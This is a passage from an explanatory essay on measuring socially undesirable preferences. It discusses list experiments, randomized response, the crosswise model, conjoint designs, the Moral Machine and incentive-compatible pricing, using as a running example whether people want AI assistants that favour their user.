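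Kuhn and Vivyan traced much of the problem in London to the 12% of respondents who answered the list quickly and couldn't recall its first or last item. The list was much less accurate than a direct question for these people, while the two methods were about equally accurate for everyone else.

In Uganda, the list raised the estimated share of evaders from 9% to 20%, but more than half of that increase came from compliant firms wrongly counted as evaders. Out of every 100 firms, the list correctly counted about 4 more evaders than the direct question did, and wrongly counted about 6 more compliant firms.

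Markhof and colleagues surveyed 3,383 businesses in two rounds and used the second to find out what causes such errors. Making the task slightly more complex greatly increased error. Answers also changed when the researchers asked about complying with tax rules instead of breaking them, and the interviewers differed in how carefully they carried out the survey. The choice of method affected the estimates far more than chance did, so an ordinary confidence interval around one method's result understates the uncertainty. The researchers propose a statistical model that combines estimates from several methods and includes the differences between them in the uncertainty.

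Bursztyn and colleagues still recommend list experiments when people fear the judgement of others. That advice follows from the theory, but the two studies with individual records give it little support. Kuhn and Vivyan suggest that lists may do better on subjects more sensitive than voting, but on tax evasion, which is one such subject, the list did no better than the direct question.

### When people undercount on purpose

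In a list experiment in Spain, Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024, *A Scent of Strategy*) asked 1,965 people how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards. The control list contained trade unionists, multimillionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the treatment list added immigrants. The list estimate of antipathy towards immigrants was 12% overall, compared with 16% when people were asked directly. Among left-wing respondents, the list estimate was minus 11%, which is impossible, compared with 5% from the direct question.

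A negative estimate means people reported fewer groups when the list was longer. If the 5% of left-wing respondents who admitted their antipathy directly also counted it on the list, the others must have left out about 16 other groups per 100 people. Rinken and colleagues think they did so on purpose. A person who dislikes drug dealers and gamblers would normally answer "two". When immigrants are on the list, that person might answer "one" so that nobody could think the count included immigrants. L. J. Zigerell had proposed this explanation in 2011 for a list experiment on racism.

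Carelessness is a weaker explanation for the result. Left-wing respondents spent almost as much extra time on the longer list as everyone else did, and the negative estimates appeared at every level of education. Reluctance to admit disliking trade unionists would have affected both groups equally. But the result needs replication before anyone relies on it, because the estimate differs from zero only at the 90% confidence level and the researchers noticed the pattern after their original prediction had failed.

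If the explanation is correct, asking only for a count doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to look good. These respondents answered online, and nobody could tell from a single number whether they disliked immigrants. Rinken and colleagues suggest that some may have been protecting their self-image, but can't rule out that respondents worried about what the survey's organizers would think. A list about AI assistants could have the same problem. Someone who strongly objects to a selfish assistant might lower their count so that it doesn't seem to include the statement about one.

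### Coin flips and birthdays

Randomized response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people by mixing chance into each answer. In one version, respondents flip a coin in private and answer the sensitive question truthfully if it lands heads. They say yes whatever the truth is if it lands tails, so nobody else can tell whether a particular yes is an admission.

Suppose 100 people answer the AI question this way and 60% of them want an assistant that favours its user. About 50 get tails and have to say yes. Of the other 50, who have to answer truthfully, 30 say yes and 20 say no. The researchers know that about 50 of the 80 yes answers were forced, so they subtract those and estimate that 30 of the remaining 50 people, or 60%, want such an assistant.

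The method fails if people don't follow the instructions. Someone who gets tails has to say yes to wanting a selfish assistant even if they find the idea repugnant. If 10 of the 50 people who got tails refused, the estimate would fall to 40%. This is a realistic worry because many of the German students refused to click on a statement they rejected, even though clicking would have earned money for a children's charity. In a study by John and colleagues, 23% of participants had lied about where they were. A direct question gave an estimate of 19%, and randomized response gave minus 26%. The researchers found that the procedure made the question seem more sensitive, so people became more guarded.

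Trust is also a problem. Coutts and Jann found that fewer than 23% of respondents believed randomized response made them completely anonymous, although more than 79% said they fully understood the instructions.

Some results favour randomized response. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that it raised reports of stigmatized behaviour by 11 points on average. In the study of social security fraud, 43% and 49% admitted it in two versions of the technique, compared with 25% face to face, but everyone in the sample had committed fraud, so the study couldn't show whether the method wrongly counts innocent people as guilty. Höglinger and Jann's cheating games included both honest players and cheats, and none of the three versions they tested was more accurate than the direct question. In the dice game, one version wrongly counted 12% of honest players as cheats,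 compared with 1% for the direct question.

The crosswise model avoids forced answers. Respondents consider two questions, one sensitive and one harmless, and say only whether their answers are the same or different. The harmless question might be whether their mother was born between January and March, which is true of about a quarter of people. If 60% of respondents want an assistant that favours its user, 15% would answer yes to both questions and 30% no to both, so 45% would say "the same". Researchers can work backwards from that figure to the 60%. Neither answer sounds like an admission, so respondents have no obviously safe choice.

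Careless answers affect this method, as they do list experiments. People who choose between "the same" and "different" at random look like a group in which half have the trait. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas, 2021) compared crosswise and direct estimates for 141 items and found an average difference of 4.88 points. For a trait that 10% of people have, 12% of respondents answering at random would produce almost the same difference, even if no one answered more honestly.

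Their other findings complicate this explanation, because the difference was larger among highly educated groups such as students, who should make fewer mistakes, than in samples of the general population. Educated people may understand the protection better and so answer more honestly, or researchers may ask students about different things. Schnell and Thomas question how much the crosswise model improves answers from the general population, the group a survey about AI would usually need.

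Researchers can also protect privacy without adding noise. Blair and colleagues mention secret ballots, screens between interviewer and respondent, and recorded questions played through headphones. These hide answers from an interviewer or a bystander with little loss of precision, although whoever holds the data can often link the answers to people later. Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025) propose "ballot-bag surveys" in *Unbiased and Accurate* as a way to avoid choosing between a biased direct question and an imprecise indirect one.

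### Can a count make it easier to be honest with oneself?

Blair and colleagues agree with Bursztyn and colleagues that a list experiment can't reduce bias from self-image. To count the statements that apply to them, people have to consider each one, so they have already admitted or denied the selfish wish to themselves before they give a number.

This argument may overlook that people who protect their self-image seem to care about what they put into words, as well as about what they know. The men in Pakistan who turned down a bonus did so to avoid ticking a box, although they would have learned nothing new about their opinion of the US government by ticking it. A respondent who answers "three" never has to say that they want to come before strangers. If people judge themselves partly by their own statements, as theories of self-signalling propose, answering with a number gives them much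 less to judge themselves by than answering "yes".

A survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election provides some evidence that list experiments help. Eric Kramon gave one group a list that included receiving money from a party or politician, and another group a list that included voting for one because of the money. The list and the direct question gave similar estimates of how many people received money, but the list gave a clearly higher estimate of how many let it influence their vote. Carelessness should have raised both list estimates, so it doesn't easily explain this difference. People seem to have been more willing to include the embarrassing item in a count than to admit it directly, but we can't tell from the survey whether they were embarrassed in front of the interviewer or ashamed to admit it to themselves.

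A vague answer also makes dishonesty easier. Saying "no" when the truth is yes is plainly a lie, and people who want to think of themselves as honest may avoid it. Leaving one statement out of a count feels more like a slip. A list could therefore reduce both the discomfort of admitting a selfish wish and the discomfort of denying it, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. Neither effect applies to people who sincerely believe the flattering answer, since they will give it in any format.

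Respondents in the London voting study answered online, with no interviewer, between two and seven weeks after the election. More than a quarter of the non-voters still claimed to have voted, even though the question said that many people hadn't managed to. The list experiment did not noticeably reduce this share. If the false claims were mainly meant to look good to others, the list should have reduced them. Self-image would explain why it didn't, but so would distrust of the polling company, which knew who its panel members were.

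The voting results can also give a rough idea of how well a list would have to work on the AI question. Kuhn and Vivyan estimate that up to 14% of their respondents answered the list carelessly, assuming that careless answers count for and against the trait equally often. About half of those answers would be wrong, or 7 in every 100. In New Zealand, where few people failed to vote, the direct question misclassified only about 2 in 100, so even a list that ended all deliberate lying would have done worse. On the AI question, the direct question misclassifies 20 in 100. A list would cut the errors to 7 if all 20 are hiding their preference only from the researchers, but would raise them to about 24 if all 20 are hiding it from themselves and the count doesn't help. The list makes fewer errors than the direct question only if it reveals at least a quarter of the hidden answers.

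Researchers could test whether list experiments reduce distortion from self-image by giving people an anonymous online survey, where they have little reason to fear an audience. They would randomly assign each person a direct question, a list containing the sensitive statement, or a list with a harmless placebo in its place. If the sensitive list still yielded a higher estimate of selfish preferences than the direct question, after researchers adjusted for errors on the placebo, the most likely explanation would be that people find it easier to include a selfish wish in a count than to state it directly.

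## Do conjoint designs and forced choices reveal trade-offs people would not admit?

In a conjoint design, respondents choose between two options that differ in several features at once, and researchers work out from many such choices how much each feature matters. The sensitive subject is only one of these features, so respondents are never asked about it on its own. Marketing researchers developed the method to study products, and political scientists now use it to study preferences about candidates, immigrants and housing. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, estimate that it is used in about 14,000 surveys a year. A vignette design follows the same logic but puts the features into a short written description, which respondents usually rate on a scale.

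For the AI question, researchers could describe each assistant by its price, its accuracy, what it does with conversations and whose interests it favours. A computer sets each feature at random, so one respondent might see this pair:

| Feature | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $10 | $20 |
| Accuracy | Wrong in 1 answer out of 10 | Wrong in 1 answer out of 20 |
| Conversations | Stores them | Deletes them |
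| When interests conflict | Favours its user | Weighs everyone equally |

Someone who picks A saves $10 a month and gets an assistant that will book the last clinic appointment for them. Nobody can tell from this one choice which of the two they wanted.

Suppose 100 people make five choices each. They see 500 pairs, or 1,000 assistants, about half of which favour their user. If respondents pick 280 of the 500 partial assistants (56%) and 220 of the 500 impartial ones (44%), the difference of 12 percentage points is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). The AMCE is the change in the probability that people choose an option when researchers change one of its features, averaged over the respondents and over all combinations of the other features. Because the computer sets prices at random, partial assistants are no cheaper on average than impartial ones, so price can't explain the difference.

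In half of the pairs, both assistants have the same policy, so respondents can't express a preference between the policies. These pairs pull both rates towards 50%. In the 250 pairs where the policies differ, respondents pick the partial assistant 155 times, or 62% of the time. Clayton and colleagues recommend analysing whole choices this way instead of treating the two options in a pair as separate observations.

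### What the average conceals

The 62% is an average that combines how many people prefer a partial assistant with how strongly they prefer it, so it isn't the share of people who want one. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weaker ones in this kind of average.

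Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer a partial assistant to an impartial one, but they compare price first, then accuracy, then privacy, and consider whose interests the assistant favours only if all three are equal. The other 40 always pick the impartial one, whatever its other features. If price, accuracy and privacy have two levels each, a partial and an impartial assistant tie on all three in one pair out of eight, and the 60 then pick the partial one. In the other pairs, each assistant is equally likely to be better on the first feature that differs, so the 60 pick the partial one half the time. Overall, they pick it about 56% of the time, and the whole sample picks it only 34% of the time, although most people prefer it.

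A company can use the 34% to judge which assistant would sell, but researchers can't use it to work out how many people hold a value, even if every respondent chooses honestly.

### Two reasons to expect more honesty

Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2021), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, proposed two ways a conjoint could reduce the bias. The first, which they call imperception, is that respondents who are busy comparing several features may not notice that one of them is sensitive. The second, rationalization, is that respondents who do notice can still choose what they want, because the other features give them an innocent explanation.

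Imperception should work on self-image as well as social image, since people can't think less of themselves for something they haven't noticed. But respondents have to notice whose interests the assistant favours, or it can't influence their choice, without noticing what the choice suggests about them. Horiuchi and colleagues acknowledge eye-tracking research suggesting that people are good at finding the few features in a table that matter to them. If so, the respondents who most want a partial assistant are also the most likely to notice that they are choosing one.

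Rationalization looks more promising for self-image. It gives people an excuse for selfish choices, as did the option to stay ignorant in the dictator games, which reduced generosity even when nobody could identify the participants. But if the impartial assistant is also cheaper, more accurate and more private, the only reason left to pick the other assistant is selfish. A respondent who picks the selfish assistant in pair after pair may also start to notice the pattern.

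Neither mechanism works on people who sincerely believe they would give up the appointment. In a 2018 draft, Horiuchi and colleagues said they expected the method to act most directly on impression management.

### An experiment with running shoes

Earlier researchers found that people gave less flattering answers in vignettes than in response to direct questions, such as weaker support for equal pay between men and women. Horiuchi and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't separate greater honesty from other effects of the format, so they compared two conjoints.

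In their first study, people used a seven-point scale to rate how likely they were to buy pairs of athletic shoes. The sensitive feature was whether the shoes used eco-friendly materials, which people might claim to care about more than they do. In the partially randomized design, the two pairs of shoes differed only in their materials, so respondents could not overlook that feature or attribute their choice to another one. In the fully randomized design, brand, price, colour and the other features varied too.

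Attention affects the comparison because when only one feature differs, people have to base their ratings on it, so its effect grows even if nobody is trying to look good. To allow for this, the researchers ran both designs again with gel cushioning as a placebo. They recruited 3,417 people online, asked about their attitudes, and randomly assigned the 3,075 who returned a week later to one of the four versions. Each person rated 20 pairs.

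The main analysis covered 1,444 people who seemed prone to the bias, because they had expressed no strongly anti-environmental views and scored high on a questionnaire about impression management. The table gives each feature's effect in points on the seven-point scale. The ratios are calculated from the published effects.

| Respondents and feature | Only this feature differs | All features vary | Drop | Ratio |
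|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to bias: gel cushioning | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| Prone to bias: eco-friendly materials | 1.86 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 3.0 |
| Others: gel cushioning | 1.27 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 3.2 |
| Others: eco-friendly materials | 1.47 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 3.1 |

Among people prone to the bias, the drop was 0.39 points larger for eco-friendly materials than for gel cushioning (95% interval 0.12 to 0.66). Horiuchi and colleagues interpret this difference as bias that the full conjoint removed. It equals about two thirds of the effect that remained.

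This interpretation assumes that forced attention adds the same number of points to both features. The ratios suggest that attention may instead have multiplied both effects by three, which would leave no extra drop to attribute to honesty. Before collecting the data, Horiuchi and colleagues had named the comparison of ratios as their main test, and it showed no significant difference. In hindsight they consider both tests equally justifiable, and the shoe experiment doesn't settle which one is right.

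They also point out that the extra drop among the other respondents was only 0.13 points and not statistically significant, as one would expect if the method worked by reducing bias. But the two estimates are so imprecise that the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

Their second study used congressional candidates, some of whom had been involved in a sexual harassment scandal. The researchers told half of the respondents that they might invite them to a face-to-face interview about their answers, instead of adding a harmless feature for comparison. They expected this warning to make people judge the scandal more harshly, especially in the partial design, because the full design gave people more cover. In the whole sample, the warning made almost no difference in either design. The scandal reduced support for a candidate by 2.63 points without the warning and 2.69 with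 it in the partial design, and by 2.17 and 2.21 points in the full design. Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that most respondents did not find the subject sensitive.

They then used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to find the tenth of respondents whom the warning seemed to affect most. In this group, the full conjoint again appeared to reduce the bias by about two thirds of the feature's effect. The method did not use a person's own answers to decide whether that person belonged in the group, which guards against an obvious form of circularity. However, they had planned to analyse the full sample. The estimated reduction shrank when they included more people or used less flexible settings, and three other algorithms gave estimates in the same direction but of widely different sizes.

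The published paper describes these results as exploratory and in need of confirmation. Clayton and colleagues, who include Horiuchi, cite it more confidently as showing that conjoint designs have low social desirability bias. Both studies also concentrate on the wish to impress other people, so we would learn little about self-image even from a clear success. The first study selected respondents by their tendency towards impression management and left out the questions about self-deception, and the second threatened its respondents with an interviewer.

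### Making the sensitive feature harder to see

In *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments*, Dahl (2018) randomly assigned 7,059 respondents across two studies to one of three conjoint designs. The designs differed in how noticeable the sensitive features were and how easily people could justify an improper choice. They changed what people thought the research was about, but had no detectable effect on which candidates respondents preferred.

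This counts against imperception. If people choose more honestly when they don't notice what a study is about, those who guessed its purpose should have chosen differently from those who didn't. Perhaps the respondents had little to hide, like most of those in the scandal study. The result is a reason not to distort a design to disguise its purpose, but it doesn't show that any of the three designs produced honest answers.

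A between-subject design disguises the sensitive feature more thoroughly by showing each respondent only one version of it. Half of the sample would see only assistants that favour their user, the other half only impartial ones, and researchers would compare the average ratings. This protects respondents' self-image because none of them has to choose partiality over impartiality. Unlike in a list experiment, they have no individual answer to hide, even from themselves, since the preference shows only in the difference between the two groups.

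Walzenbach (2019), in *Hiding Sensitive Topics by Design?*, tested such a design with 1,201 residents of Konstanz, Germany. They read descriptions of families and rated whether each family's childcare fee was unfairly low or high, on a scale from −5 to 5. The families were Christian, Muslim or not religious. Some respondents saw a mix of these families, while others saw only one kind.

Respondents who saw a mixture of families rated the fees of Muslim families only 0.07 points lower than those of non-religious families, which means they thought Muslim families should pay slightly more. The difference was 0.39 points between respondents who saw only Muslim families and those who saw only non-religious families. We would expect a larger difference between the separate groups if people suppress a prejudice when they can compare their own answers, but the increase from 0.07 to 0.39 fell just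 short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.078).

The result may also have a less troubling explanation. Only respondents without a religion wanted religious families to pay more, and they wanted this for Christians as well as Muslims. Walzenbach suggests they may have thought religious families had their own nurseries and that public ones should mainly serve everyone else. An earlier vignette study by Auspurg and colleagues, on whether women should earn less, found a difference in the opposite direction. Respondents showed a bias against women only when they saw both sexes, though that change was not statistically significant either.

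The strongest evidence that conjoint answers resemble real decisions comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to vote by secret ballot on immigrants' citizenship applications, using leaflets that described each applicant. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared those votes with later survey answers about similar profiles. The applicants' features mattered in much the same way in both, and the survey design in which people compared two applicants came closest to the real votes. This suggests that respondents didn't change their answers much to look good to others. The comparison can't show whether self-image distorted the answers, because it could have distorted the secret votes in the same way.

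### How much of a conjoint answer is noise?

Comparing two lists of features is harder than answering a question, and people make mistakes. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies with new respondents. At the end of each series of choices, they showed the first pair again with the left and right options swapped. Only moments had passed, and none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question. On average, respondents made the same choice 77% of the time, about halfway between chance (50%) and perfect consistency.

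This figure makes it possible to estimate how often people choose the option they don't prefer. If they do so with probability τ, their two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Agreement of 75% implies that τ is about 0.15, so roughly 15 choices out of every 100 are mistakes. Mistakes pull every result towards 50%, because the more popular option has more supporters to lose. Researchers can undo this:

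true share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

In the AI example, respondents picked the partial assistant in 62% of the pairs where the policies differed. With τ at 0.15, the corrected figure is 67%. Researchers correct the AMCE by dividing it by 1 − 2τ, which here raises it from 12 points to 17.

The correction matters most for comparisons between groups. Clayton and colleagues often found lower consistency among younger, non-white and male respondents, and a less consistent group looks more indifferent than it is. Across thousands of comparisons in the eight studies, the correction enlarged the difference between groups in about 82% of cases, shrank it in 12% and reversed it in 5%. In one of the original studies, Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

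None of this removes social desirability bias. The formula assumes that mistakes are unrelated to what people prefer, and Clayton and colleagues mention that errors affecting only one option could require a different correction. Suppose 60% of respondents want the partial assistant, but a third of them always pick the impartial one to protect their image. Ordinary mistakes would then raise the observed share choosing the partial assistant from 40% to 43%, and the correction would return it to 40%, further from the true 60%.

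We can't identify honest answers by their consistency either. When Clayton and colleagues asked direct questions about party and policy twice, a week apart, between 87% and 97% of the answers matched, compared with 80% for a conjoint. Direct answers may be more consistent because the questions are easier, but people can also easily repeat a flattering answer.

### The Moral Machine and the missing option

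The best-known conjoint study on machine ethics was the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016 where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories, using AMCEs to estimate the importance of nine factors, including the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's.

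Few people would tell an interviewer that an old person's life is worth less, but these results aren't clearly a success for indirect measurement, because the dilemmas did little to hide what they measured. Many contrasted groups that differed in one trait, such as age, much like the partial design in the shoe experiment. At the end, the site also showed visitors a summary of their own preferences next to other people's, which made it hard for them to avoid learning what they valued.

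The Moral Machine's format could also create the preferences it measured. Every visitor had to let one group die, and could not say that the car should ignore age or sex. A person who thinks the car should ignore age may still save the child when forced to choose, and the Moral Machine recorded that reluctant choice in the same way as a firm conviction. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) gave people the option of equal treatment, and most chose it.

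It is hard to say which format drew more honest answers. Equal treatment is the respectable answer, so offering it may have let people avoid admitting that they favour the young. Or they may sincerely want cars to treat people equally, and resent having to choose. In a conjoint about assistants, a third policy, such as asking the user each time, would raise the same problem. Some people would choose it because they want it, and others to avoid deciding whether they are selfish. Bigman and Gray showed that the options offered affect the answers, but finding out why people chose equality would take a further test, such as one in which they had to give something up to choose it.

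The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques criticized the project on other grounds in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019). She argued that programming a car means setting a policy for all accidents, whereas the website's users judged one accident at a time. A choice between two assistants also doesn't show which policy people would want every assistant to follow.

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, later put the dilemmas to language models and found that they broadly shared people's preference for saving humans and larger groups, with some marked differences between models. Such comparisons use the Moral Machine's results as the human standard, so the missing option affects them too.

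### When people change their minds

Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and some people changed much more often than others. Participants changed their answers more often on cases that they found difficult or took longer to answer.

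That last finding means carelessness isn't the full explanation, because careless people tend to answer quickly. Some participants were probably torn. Clayton and colleagues' correction assumes that everyone has one true preference for each pair and sometimes fails to report it. A person torn between two patients may have no such preference, and the correction would make their view look firmer than it is.

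Later studies of kidney allocation support this concern. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about their reasoning and found that some lacked confidence in their decisions or changed their opinions. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), they followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to the same case about 6% to 20% of the time, and some also changed the weight they gave to the patients' features. Random slips should leave those weights roughly unchanged, so some people seem to have reconsidered what matters.

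Self-image could contribute to such changes. Someone might favour a younger patient on Monday, feel uncomfortable about it and favour the older one on Thursday. None of these studies tested this. Self-image could also distort answers without changing them over time, since a person who always gives the flattering answer would look stable.

### Choosing between equally attractive statements

Psychologists have used another kind of forced choice since the 1950s. They pair equally flattering statements and ask which describes the respondent better, rather than hiding a sensitive feature among others. The Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, an early example, paired statements with similar ratings for social desirability. For the AI question, respondents might choose between "an assistant should be loyal to the person it works for" and "an assistant should be fair to everyone it affects". If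 people admire loyalty and fairness equally, neither answer makes them look better, to others or to themselves.

Most of the evidence on whether forced choice reduces faking comes from personality tests for job applicants. Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, combined earlier studies and found that scores on forced-choice tests rose only slightly when people had a reason to fake. As with list experiments, though, the averages can hide individual errors. Heggestad and colleagues (2006), in *Forced-Choice Assessments of Personality for Selection*, compared people's scores when they answered honestly with their scores when told to fake. Faking inflated average scores less on the forced-choice test than on ordinary rating scales, but it distorted individuals' scores just as much.

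One reason is that matched statements are equally flattering only on average and only for a particular purpose. Even if two traits are equally admirable in general, someone applying for an accounting job can work out which one the employer wants. On the AI question, some people will find loyalty more flattering and others fairness. The studies also provide little evidence about self-image, because participants had a real or imagined employer to impress.

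Matching the statements also changes the question. A respondent who chooses loyalty endorses an admirable principle without having to think about the stranger who needed the appointment more. If the researchers mention that stranger to make the statement more specific, loyalty starts to look selfish and the two statements no longer match.

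## Do real stakes show what people value?

People in a conjoint study can choose the impartial assistant without having to use it. Economists prefer to carry out at least some of the choices people make, so that a flattering answer has consequences. Some have also designed payments for answers that nobody can check, though.

### Three ways to put a price on an answer

Suppose researchers give people an AI assistant to use for a year. One respondent prefers the impartial assistant to the partial one and would switch only if paid more than $12. The researchers want to find out that amount.

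They could make her a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of either the partial assistant plus $20 or the impartial assistant and no money. If she takes the $20, they learn only that impartiality is worth less than $20 to her. Surveys that ask people to vote yes or no in an imaginary referendum have the same limitation. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) note that economists consider this format incentive-compatible if the survey has consequences and everyone would have to pay, but that it yields too little information for precise estimates.

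A multiple price list gets more information from each person. A participant sees a list of amounts, say from $0 to $50 in steps of $5, and for each one chooses between the impartial assistant and the partial assistant plus that amount. The computer then picks one row at random and carries out her choice. If she first chooses the partial assistant at $15, the researchers learn that the least she would accept to take it is between $10 and $15.

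In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, she names the figure herself. The computer then draws a price at random. If the price is above her figure, she gets the partial assistant and is paid that price. Otherwise she keeps the impartial assistant and gets no money. The table shows how much better or worse off she is than if she had kept the impartial assistant.

| Figure she names | Computer draws $10 | Computer draws $17 | Computer draws $30 |
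|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | −$2 | +$5 | +$18 |
| $12 (the truth) | $0 | +$5 | +$18 |
| $20 | $0 | $0 | +$18 |

She can't do better than naming $12, whatever price the computer draws. Her figure decides whether the trade happens, but chance sets the price, so exaggerating can't get her a better deal. Naming $20 could make her turn down $17 for something worth $12 to her, and naming $8 could make her accept $10 for it. The price list works the same way, because exaggerating would mean choosing the item on rows where she would rather have the money.

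But if she also wants to think of herself as someone who can't be bought, she might name $50 and accept that she will miss some good offers.

### How far stated and real payments differ

Economists have compared these procedures with hypothetical versions of the same choices, mostly by asking what people would pay for something. The difference between hypothetical and real choices is called hypothetical bias. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies and found that the stated amount was typically 1.35 times the real one, though a few studies showed much larger gaps. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a more recent meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, reports that stated amounts were twice the real ones.

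Self-image can't explain the whole gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* pooled 77 studies of the gap for ordinary products, and few people buy groceries to feel virtuous. The gap can also run the other way. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, quotes a 2019 paper by Krčál and colleagues, which reports that most studies find people pay more to save travel time than they say they would. People may be bad at imagining a traffic jam, or at remembering what else they need their money for.

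*Self-image and valuation of moral goods* (Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, 2012) tried to isolate the effect of self-image by having people choose between options that included either a contribution to a WWF conservation project or a restaurant voucher. Some participants made imaginary choices, while others used real money. Those making imaginary choices were willing to give up significantly more for the WWF project than those using real money, but there was no such gap for the voucher. Carelessness with imaginary money doesn't seem to explain this result, since it should have inflated both figures.

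Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter explain the result with a model in which people enjoy seeing themselves as moral. They also found signs that the real payments for the WWF project were too high, because people seemed to value such contributions more inside the experiment than outside it. One would expect this if donating improves people's opinion of themselves as well as supporting conservation, and an experiment draws their attention to the donation.

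An earlier version of the experiment suggests that a flattering answer can also influence later choices. In *Self Image and Choice Experiments* (2003), Svedsäter and Johansson-Stenman predicted that people would value contributions to WWF campaigns most when the choices were imaginary, less when real choices followed imaginary ones, and least when they went straight to the real choices. The results fitted that order. People who had said they would be generous may have felt they had to act accordingly. If researchers survey people about the AI assistant before letting them set it up, people's choices could therefore match their survey answers only because they gave those answers first.

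Even with real money at stake, the measured value of a moral good depends on whether people are paying for it or being paid to give it up. Economists often find that people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and some attribute this to badly designed experiments. In *The Willingness to Pay-Willingness to Accept Gap Revisited*, Biel, Johansson-Stenman and Nilsson (2011) expected the gap to persist for contributions to a good cause even in an incentive-compatible design, and their experiment with real money supported this. They link the gap largely to emotions and moral perceptions. Taking money to abandon a cause may feel worse than failing to pay for it, even though the cause loses the same amount either way.

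Where real choices are impossible, researchers sometimes warn people about hypothetical bias before they answer. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, tried this with 651 people choosing between organ transplant policies that differed in cost, lives saved and patients' quality of life. The warning reduced what people said they would pay to save lives but not what they said they would pay to improve quality of life. The study had no real payments for comparison, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Respondents can also tell from a warning about exaggeration which answers the researchers would find credible, and some may lower their figures to seem sensible.

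### What image adds to a real choice

If people get something out of looking good, a real choice measures how much they want the outcome plus how much they want the image. Bénabou and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for how much a person gains from a choice:

utility = (ve − c)a + μv̂

Here a is 1 if the person does the generous thing and 0 otherwise, and c is what they give up by doing it. e is the benefit to others, and v is how much the person cares about each unit of it, so ve is what the good deed is worth to them. The last term represents image, where v̂ is how caring an onlooker would think the person is after seeing the choice, and μ is how much that impression matters to the person. The onlooker can be the same person later, once they have forgotten how much they cared.

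When people's values are spread evenly, the formula implies that giving improves a person's image by the same amount wherever the cutoff between givers and refusers falls. Suppose a charity is worth anything from €0 to €100 to different people, and each gets a single offer to give up some money for it. If everyone who values it above €20 gives, the charity is worth €60 to the average giver and €10 to the average person who refuses. If only those above €70 give, the averages are €85 and €35. The difference is €50 in both cases. If μ is 0.6, this improvement in image is worth €30.

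Someone to whom the charity is worth €40 will therefore give up to €70 for it. At a price of €50, the 80% of people who value the charity above €20 give, although it is worth €50 to only 50%. At €70, 60% give, although it is worth that much to only 30%. Fewer people give when the price rises, but the share who give for their image stays at 30%. At prices below €30 everybody gives, so researchers can't tell who cares about the charity.

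A real price still measures people's values better than a survey does, because someone who values the charity at €5 won't give up more than €35 for it.

### Why a price list can distort more, or less

The same image concern can have different effects under a single offer and a price list. Suppose a charity is worth €80 to one person and €20 to another, and the computer draws prices at random, with every price between €0 and €100 equally likely. The second person would like to be seen as someone who values the charity at €80.

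Under a single offer at €30, the second person can look generous by giving, which leaves them €10 worse off. On a price list, they would have to turn down every price up to €80, as the more generous person does, and this would cost them €18 on average. If looking generous is worth €15 to them, they will give under the single offer and answer truthfully on the list. Bénabou and colleagues call this the discouragement effect.

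Two other effects make it cheaper to look generous on a list. The cheap-talk effect arises because the computer may draw a price above the stated limit, in which case the person takes the money and never has to act on their claim. The cheap-act effect arises because a person who does have to give loses only the price drawn, which is usually lower than the most they said they would forgo. Someone who turns down every price up to €80 gives up €40 on average when the donation goes ahead.

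These savings matter most when people care a lot about their image. Suppose looking generous is worth €35 to the second person. Giving when offered a single price of €60 would leave them €40 worse off, which is more than their image is worth to them, so they take the money. Turning down every price on the list would leave them only €32 worse off on average, so some people like them will do it. To researchers, they look like people who would refuse on principle to give up the charity at any price.

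The model therefore predicts that people will be more generous with a single offer than with a price list when image concerns are weak, and the reverse when those concerns are strong.

### A life or a hundred euros

Bénabou and colleagues tested this with 697 people at a laboratory in Bonn. Participants could take money for themselves or have the researchers donate €350 to an Indian charity, enough to treat five tuberculosis patients and, on average, save one life. Some received a single offer of €100. Others filled in a price list, choosing between the donation and each amount from €0 to €200 in steps of €10.

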